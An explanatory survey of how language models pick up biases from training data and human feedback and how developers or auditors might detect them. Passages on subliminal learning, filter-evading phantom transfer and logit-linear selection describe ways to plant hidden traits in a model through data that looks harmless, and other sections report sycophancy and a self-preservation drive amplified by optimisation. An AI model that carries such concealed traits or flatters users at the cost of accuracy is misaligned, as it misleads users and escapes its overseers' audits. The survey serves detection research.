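# Can AI developers detect the biases their systems learn from data and human feedback?

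## How a model acquires a bias, and who could notice it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire systematic preferences during training. Some come from the text a model first learns from, and others from the people who rate its answers. Developers choose some of these preferences, but many others are unintended. For example, a model may favour long answers over short ones, or approve one loan applicant more readily than another with the same finances. Whether anyone can detect such a preference depends on how the model acquired it and on what the person looking for it can see.

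### Bias and unfair bias

A bias is a systematic shift in a model's output caused by some feature of the input or of the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this descriptive sense and distinguishes it from unfairness or discrimination. A bias is unfair if it violates a stated moral or legal standard.

A bias towards certain formatting wrongs nobody in particular. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that human evaluators, and many of the models that developers use to judge AI answers, strongly favour answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. Arcuschin and colleagues found a bias that can be called unfair when they tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, in the role of a loan officer. When the financial details were identical, a single sentence about the applicant's religion was sometimes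 enough to change the decision, and the model approved applicants of a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by religion, so by that standard the bias is unfair. The measurement alone does not establish unfairness, and the researchers leave that judgement to people who know the context.

### The stages of training

Training begins with text prediction. The developer gives the model an enormous body of text, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows the difference those stages make with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W.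 Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. A base model reproduces the patterns in its training text, including which qualities tend to go with which people and which words tend to follow praise, so it can acquire biases before anyone rates its answers.

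The developer next fine-tunes the model on example questions paired with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers just as it learned to predict other text. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other language models. Bias enters at this stage because the model learns the habits of the people or models that wrote the examples, along with the content.

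For many tasks nobody can write down what makes an answer good, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect such choices, called preference data, from paid workers, ordinary users or another model. Lambert estimates that one comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent but more biased.

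Raters respond to features that their instructions never mention, such as agreement with the user. This leads to sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government service for comparing chatbots, many such effects reflect tendencies of human judgement rather than annotation errors, and so are hard to remove when the data is collected. Some users may vote based on length or tone without reading both answers carefully. A developer who checks the data for labelling mistakes will tend to miss these biases, because the raters accurately reported what they preferred.

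Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them by giving any answer a score. The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

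P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible.

Suppose that raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 times in 100. To reproduce that rate, the reward model must score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula does not separate reward for quality from reward for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests how several such shortcuts could arise: for instance, length correlates with thoroughness in the training data, and vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters may penalise them less.

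A reward model can learn a bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues gave one a significant format bias with biased examples that made up less than 1% of the training set. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) may help explain why. In its analysis, only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user can shift the reward of agreement relative to correction. If the same holds for formatting, a handful of pairs that differ in a format feature can determine whether the reward model favors it, however large the rest of the dataset is.

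The reward model also carries its own bias, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The researchers traced the wider pattern behind this example to the word probabilities of the base models. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared and proved durable. Even a careful inspection of the preference data would not have revealed it.

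The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the kinds of answer that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The ideal solution to this problem has an exact form:

tuned(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is its reward. The number β sets how strongly training favors reward; Lambert writes 1/β where this version has β. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. "Base" means the model at the start of the stage, which in practice has already been fine-tuned. Real algorithms only approximate this target, in which each answer's old probability is reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

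In the earlier example, the long and short answers start out equally likely, and the long one's reward is 0.41 higher. If β is 1, the tuned model gives the long answer 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 5, it does so 88% of the time, so the raters' mild preference becomes a strong one in the model. When two answers have the same reward, tuning leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so any bias between them learned from text prediction remains.

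Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common on a given prompt exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponential of the reward among the starting model's own answers. They conclude that this stage amplifies biases without creating them, and that the source must be the learned reward. To see how often the condition holds, they took questions in which the user signals a false belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others, as the theory predicts. Companies' internal reward models may behave differently.

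In current practice, developers repeat these stages over many rounds and add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer instead of a rater. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so an outsider who finds a bias often cannot tell which stage it came from.

### Why a model need not be able to describe its biases

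None of these training stages checks whether the model can accurately describe what it has learned. Text prediction scores the next token, and reinforcement learning usually scores a whole answer. A model that has acquired a bias toward long answers will write them whether or not it can report the bias.

Suppose a user asks a model, "Do you prefer long answers?" Training treats the reply like any other answer. A rater can judge whether it sounds sensible and modest, but has no record of the model's behaviour to check it against. If anything, then, training rewards a plausible self-description over an accurate one. A developer could train a model specifically to report accurately on itself, but the standard training stages do not require this. The ability to describe its own biases might still emerge as a by-product, and only experiments can settle whether it has.

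### Who could notice

There are three candidates: the model, its developer and an auditor from outside.

The model is poorly placed to notice its own bias. A bias is a pattern over many decisions, so it does not show in a single loan decision or refusal. When the model answers, it has the text of the conversation and whatever training left in its internal numbers, or weights. It has no copy of the preference data and no log of its other conversations unless someone supplies them.

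Developers can see far more because they have the training text, the preference data, the reward model and the weights, and can run any test they like. But they struggle to know what to look for, since a dataset can contain a preference that nobody thought to check for.

The access a developer grants determines what an auditor can observe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and its activations, which are the values it computes as it processes a text. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Usage varies, and *AI Forensics Across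 White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. It treats the model's owner as the typical holder of white-box access and an external regulator as the typical black-box investigator. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access to the most advanced systems, and only at the developer's discretion.

Casper and colleagues point out that black-box results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying, and there are far too many possible inputs to cover. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied the easier case of a bias that somebody has already named. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and estimated how differently each one treated two groups. More queries and more computing power improved the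 estimates more than access to the internals did. Deeper access was decisive for another task, detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. These were toy models with five input features each, far simpler than a chatbot, but the result suggests that black-box access can be enough to measure a known bias, provided the auditor can trust that the outputs are genuine.

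### Counterfactual pairs and standards of comparison

The basic tool for measuring a bias is the counterfactual pair, two inputs or two answers that differ only in the feature under test. Anyone with black-box access to a model can use it. Arcuschin and colleagues generated their pairs automatically. For each feature, a language model wrote one version of a loan application that made the feature clear and another that removed or reversed it. A second model checked the rewrites and discarded features whose rewrites also changed something else. The model under test then made a loan decision on each version.

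Only pairs where the decision flips are evidence of influence. If religion made no difference, flips in either direction would be about equally common, and a statistical test shows whether the imbalance is too large to attribute to chance. In the Claude Sonnet 4 case, a 3.7-point gap over 2,500 applications is a net difference of roughly 90 approvals. No single pair could have established that, because one flip might be an accident. Developers can use the same method on a reward model by comparing its scores for an answer with and without its bullet points.

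The hard part is changing only one thing. A new first name can change an applicant's apparent class or age as well as their apparent ethnicity, and a longer answer usually contains more information.

Every such test also needs a standard of comparison. In a counterfactual pair, the standard is the other version of the same case. Shapira and colleagues use factual correctness, so they can call agreement with a false belief a failure. Christian and colleagues compare one family of models with another, which supports the weaker claim that Llama leans towards "Freedom" relative to Gemma. Their data don't show which of the two departs from a neutral position, or whether a neutral position exists.

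Goyal and colleagues use another standard, the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. It can give a different result from the counterfactual pair for the same system. If a lender's model weighs only income, changing the religion on an application never changes the decision, so the pairs show no bias. If members of one religion earn less on average, however, the model will approve them less often, and the group comparison will show a gap. Both measurements are correct, but an auditor has to settle the legal or moral question of which one bears on fairness before either can count as evidence of unfair bias.

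## Studies of biases learned from training data

Reading the training data before training starts can reveal a bias only if the bias is visible in the data. The first well-known cases involve systems that score patients or job applicants and are much simpler than chatbots. In these cases the evidence was visible, but nobody had made the right comparison. More recent experiments with language models have produced data in which a reader would find no sign of the bias.

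### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from dedicated nurses. These tools score roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms, using a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the care programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

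The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

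The bias came from the label, which is the outcome an algorithm learns to predict. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs. Sicker people cost more on average, which made cost seem a reasonable proxy for health needs. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and unequal treatment within the health system. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore score a Black patient lower than an equally ill White patient. Deleting race from the inputs cannot fix this, because the disparity is in the costs the algorithm learns to predict.

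Would an inspection have found it? The researchers' test compares the average outcome Y of Black and White patients who have the same score R:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The algorithm shows little racial bias when judged by cost, but a large one when judged by illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An inspector who checked the algorithm only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would therefore have approved it. The industry checked algorithms in this way. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The bias showed only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with health records.

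They also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, all without race, to test how much the choice of label mattered. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. A new label that combined health with cost removed 84% of the measured bias. The developer already had enough data to find the bias, and found it after outsiders told it what to compare.

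### Amazon's hiring tool

There is less public evidence on Amazon's hiring tool. It comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five people familiar with the project. Amazon began building the tool in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs covered ten years, and most came from men.

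By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool treated men and women differently when rating applicants for technical jobs. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in captain of a women's chess club, and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an American Civil Liberties Union commentary, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for CVs resembling those in its training data is almost bound to reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce.

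Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the offending terms, but according to Dastin's sources, the models might still discriminate in other ways. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Someone reading the CVs could have predicted trouble with "women's", but hardly anyone would list "executed" as a marker of sex. Many of the 50,000 terms may each carry a little information about the applicant, and removing the obvious ones leaves the others in place.

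Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people, with results close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin gives no measurement of the bias.

"Fairness through unawareness" means removing the sensitive attribute from the data in the hope of preventing bias. Kusner and Loftus explain the difficulty with this approach in a 2020 *Nature* article, which Stoyanovich and Wood include in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. An algorithm that advises on parole may leave out ethnicity but keep the number of previous offences, which can itself reflect biased policing. Most data have similar problems, so developers must either discard nearly all of their data or keep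 data that carry the bias.

### Subliminal learning

Developers now train language models partly on text that other models wrote, and OpenAI has described a bias in its own models that spread through reused outputs. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a bias can pass from one model to another through text with no apparent connection to that bias. They called this subliminal learning, and their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

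Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. They gave a "teacher" model a standing instruction saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 valid examples. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these examples without showing it the instruction about cats. They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each, and counted how often it named cats.

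The effect can be very large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. One student then named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. The lists contained only numbers, so a person who read all of them would not have seen the preference.

Another student, trained on the same lists but by a different method, named the cat 3% of the time. This student was trained with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. The first was trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each matrix of weights. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the width they share. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million numbers independently,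 while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts only 8,192.

Why should numbers carry a fondness for cats? Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation that depends on teacher and student having the same starting weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its bias. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by approximately J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) records how the output responds to each weight. Suppose the student starts from the original weights and takes one small training step of size η to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If the error is half the squared difference between the outputs, the step is ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

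d · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d = η‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and it moves the student towards that change whenever their outputs differ. This holds whatever x is about, including lists of numbers. The argument covers only a single small step, and it can't be used to predict how much of any particular trait the student will pick up. It also assumes that the bias is in the teacher's weights, but in many experiments the bias is in the instructions. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs also differ from the teacher's for other reasons, and the argument no longer holds.

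The first experiments fitted this theory. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that in Cloud and colleagues' tests, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Tang, Anand and Paulo later tested the requirement more closely in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used small open models, mainly versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows the share of students that favoured the target animal more than any control did, and how much those students gained over their own controls.

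| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

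Some transfer took place in every condition, so the teacher and student do not strictly need to start from the same model. When they did not, the effect was usually tiny, and the strongest cases in Pythia often needed such long training that the student's general command of language suffered. Pairs built from the same model no longer had a consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token instead of from its numbers.

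Other replications found the effect fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' runs, a student named the wolf 50% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and 13% when it used none. The researchers saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that an instructed teacher passed on its preference in only one of four models, and that a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer.

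Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, because it was weak at very low and very high ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues disputed this after tuning the learning rate separately for each rank, which made transfer strongest at rank 1 and steadily weaker as rank increased. Other ways of restraining the student, such as penalizing large changes to the weights, also strengthened transfer. Full fine-tuning transferred the preference too, but needed orders of magnitude more data. Since Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning, the claim that LoRA is essential looks wrong. But transfer does depend on training settings, which is a problem for anyone inspecting data, because the same file can produce a strong bias or almost none depending on how a model is later trained on it.

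Dubiński and colleagues transferred a bias closer to discrimination than a fondness for cats is. They trained a teacher model to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher then produced lists of numbers, with no names or French. A student model trained on these lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names, and the rule carried over to female names that the teacher had never seen. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

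### Values inherited from the base model

Sometimes the bias does not come from the new data, as with the two reward models that had the same training, after which one favoured "Love" and the other "Freedom". To see whether other models also differed in this way, Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama.

The researchers started with a method called exhaustive token search. A researcher gives the reward model every token in its vocabulary as a one-word reply and ranks the scores, so nobody has to guess in advance which words will matter. To interpret the rankings, the researchers used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers "agency", meaning individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and another covers "communion", meaning relationships (love, family, friendship). They scored these words as answers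 to 54 questions, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst.

On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so it is unlikely that each family favours certain words regardless of the question. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and only relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

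The same split appeared in the language models underneath, both before and after their makers had trained them to follow instructions. To compare two language models directly, the researchers gave each token a score. If Gemma gives the token probability p as an answer and Llama gives it probability q, the score is

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

A positive score means that Llama favours the token, and the first factor shrinks the score of tokens that neither model would produce. In one comparison of 85,517 tokens for the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. To test the score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the score identified all ten.

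The researchers tested whether preference data could remove the difference by training their own reward models, built on small versions of Gemma and Llama, with about 77,000 preference pairs. The gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. When they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, they found that it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference. Lambert estimates that each human comparison costs a dollar or more, so collecting that many would cost at least $100,000.

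A reward model built on Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the other two even with the largest amount of data. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved features of the base model. All these training runs used models of two or three billion parameters, and the tests used one-word answers about two kinds of value, so the figure of 100,000 pairs may not hold for other values or larger models.

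A developer can look for such a difference by scoring the same list of words with reward models built on different base models. The comparison requires no preference data.

### What an inspection of data can establish

Reading the training data can sometimes reveal a bias that filters miss. In a variant of subliminal learning called phantom transfer, the teacher model has a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary requests instead of continuing lists of numbers. Filters remove every mention of the country, and a judge model that knows the target flags subtler signs. The preference still transfers to the student model, and it can transfer between model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) links transfer between families to prompts that cover a broad range of subjects. According to Feng and colleagues, however, later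 work found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered answers, and people and judge models could often identify the preference by reading those answers.

Bias is harder to detect in lists of numbers, though it can leave a statistical trace. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. So an auditor who also had numbers from an unbiased copy of the teacher might notice a difference, at least for some models, but the frequencies would not reveal that the trait was a fondness for dogs.

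A third method, logit-linear selection, needs no newly written text. It starts from an existing preference dataset and a biasing instruction s, and scores each pair by how far the instruction shifts a model towards the preferred answer:

w = [log π(preferred | p, s) − log π(rejected | p, s)] − [log π(preferred | p) − log π(rejected | p)]

Here p is the prompt and π is the probability that the model gives an answer. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores, and a student model trained on them can pick up the bias. Every pair comes unaltered from the original dataset, so reading them one at a time shows nothing wrong. An auditor with the full dataset could compute the same scores and look for an imbalance, but only if they already suspected a particular bias.

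Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest examining data by computing each example's gradient, the direction in which training on that example would push a model's weights. They induced a trait in a teacher model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and found that the gradients of the data the teacher then generated correlated with that vector. The method is promising for auditors, but it needs white-box access, and so far researchers have tested it by comparing the gradients with a vector they already had.

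Inspecting data can therefore confirm a bias that somebody already suspects if they have the right comparison, such as illness as well as cost, or the full dataset as well as the selected part. It cannot show that a dataset is safe to train on, since Feng and colleagues got 3% and 87% from the same lists. Training a model on the data and testing it against a control is more reliable. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues created a control by training a second student on the same prompts, answered by an unmodified model. Such a test also depends on asking the right questions. Many of Feng and colleagues' students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests.

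## Studies of biases learned from human feedback

Preference datasets are easier to search for bias than ordinary training text because every row records a choice. Researchers can look for features of an answer that predict raters will choose it, without deciding beforehand which features to suspect. They can also test the reward model, then try to remove any biases they find.

### Finding preferences in the data

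*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) introduces a method for describing what the raters in a dataset prefer, and applies it to seven public datasets. One contains votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Another, HH-RLHF, comes from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants. The raters for PRISM and Community Alignment talked with models about values, and a fifth dataset draws on votes by Reddit users. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because raters may choose those answers for their correctness, which the method is unlikely to detect.

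The method starts by using an embedding model to convert two answers into long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one list from the other shows how the answers differ, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers by reading them.

A sparse autoencoder then breaks this record into parts. This small neural network learns to reconstruct each record from a limited set of features. It had 32 features per dataset and used about four for any one pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards representing a single recognisable difference, such as emojis in one answer and none in the other.

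At this point the features have no names, so for each one, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what separates the answers. A second model, given only that description, marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. If these marks do not correlate with the feature's actual values, the researchers discard the feature.

The raters' choices enter only in the last step, a regression that estimates how each feature changes the chance that raters prefer answer A:

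P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature in A relative to B, ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient β measures the feature's effect when the two answers are equally long. Without the γℓ term, features that are only correlated with length would show up as preferences. The researchers also express each effect as a change in win rate, the share of comparisons that an answer wins.

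Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within a dataset's answer pairs its measurable preferences. The features that predict the raters' choices are its expressed preferences. A dataset cannot reveal a preference about something on which its answer pairs never differ. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus b to any answer that appeals to tradition, and in every pair either both answers do so or neither does. When both do, the predicted choice depends on

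(r(A) + b) − (r(B) + b) = r(A) − r(B)

The bonus b cancels, so the data fit equally well whether b is zero, large or negative. Training on these pairs therefore provides no signal for correcting b. The bonus may come from the base model, like the leanings towards "Love" and "Freedom" that Christian and colleagues found.

PRISM and Community Alignment show that the source of the answers strongly affects how they differ. Raters for both datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differ in content, such as whether they discuss the environment or social justice. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying any raters,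 because the first steps of the method use only the answers.

The table gives examples of expressed preferences from five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often the feature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
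| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

The LMArena result on refusals is the most worrying. The researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often contained unsafe content. Visitors overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe answer. The raters for HH-RLHF had the opposite preference, so a developer who combines the two datasets, as is common, trains on contradictory signals.

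The sustainability result shows that a feature's description isn't enough to explain why raters made their choices. The pairs suggest that raters passed over answers about sustainability because it had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmental concerns seems less likely, since 75% of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including in answers where it is relevant.

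Movva and colleagues tested the method against explanations that Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. The method had no access to these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, according to a judge model, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. Loose descriptions evidently match many explanations by chance, so the evidence for the method is the 27-point gap.

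The features also leave much unexplained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, while a reward model trained on the full text of the answers reached 0.766. The features therefore capture about two thirds of what a reward model can learn from these datasets. This kind of inspection would miss a preference in the remaining third, and with only 32 features per dataset, a rare preference may well have no feature of its own. This gap is serious because Zhang and colleagues produced a strong format bias with less than 1% of the training data.

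The researchers caution that the features may not have caused the raters' choices. This matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because the model can learn any feature that correlates with those choices.

### From uneven data to biased reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traces five features from preference data into reward models: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers first examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork dataset, which was used to train all four reward models in the study. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

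They then built counterfactual pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Both answers in a pair were rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting were present in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the model's.

For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from those of the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features, the correlation between having a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. With content held roughly constant, then, people mildly disliked these features while the reward model clearly favoured them. A small imbalance in the data, such as the 54.4% for jargon, can therefore accompany a strong preference in the model.

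List structure is an exception. The models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% in the training data, but people who judged the same pairs favoured it about as often as the models did. A feature has more influence on both people and models when the two versions differ in nothing else. Comparing a reward model with its training data can therefore overstate a bias, and it is fairer to compare the model with people judging the same pairs.

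### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Suppose that one in ten of a model's answers mentions a certain brand, and that the reward model gives those answers a tiny bonus. The developer uses best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest reward. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the bonus decides the contest however small it is. The winning answer mentions the brand whenever at least one of the N does, which has probability

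1 − 0.9^N

This is 10% with one answer, 34% with four, and 81% with sixteen. Real answers differ in quality, so a tiny bonus only changes which answer is chosen when the best ones are nearly equal, and the percentage grows more slowly. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of long and short answers.

A bias can also grow when the rater doesn't favor it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a small open model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 rated the answers only on helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Even so, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. The ratings recorded which answer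 was better but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the keyword along with the quality.

The researchers repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation, and all nine grew. When they removed the link between bias and quality, the keyword did not spread, but even a weak link raised its frequency from 11% to 33%.

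One test by Hahm and colleagues shows that counterfactual pairs can miss a behaviour that optimisation makes more common. The test used four reward models that other teams had trained. In counterfactual pairs, all four scored answers with the keyword lower, so an auditor would have found no bias towards it. Best-of-N sampling with these models still made the keyword more common, because the answers that contained it were better in other ways. This fits the condition that Shapira and colleagues proved, which depends only on whether a behaviour and a high reward go together among the model's own answers. A developer who tests only the reward model would miss the problem. Counting the keyword in the language model's answers before and after optimisation would reveal it, if somebody thought to count that word.

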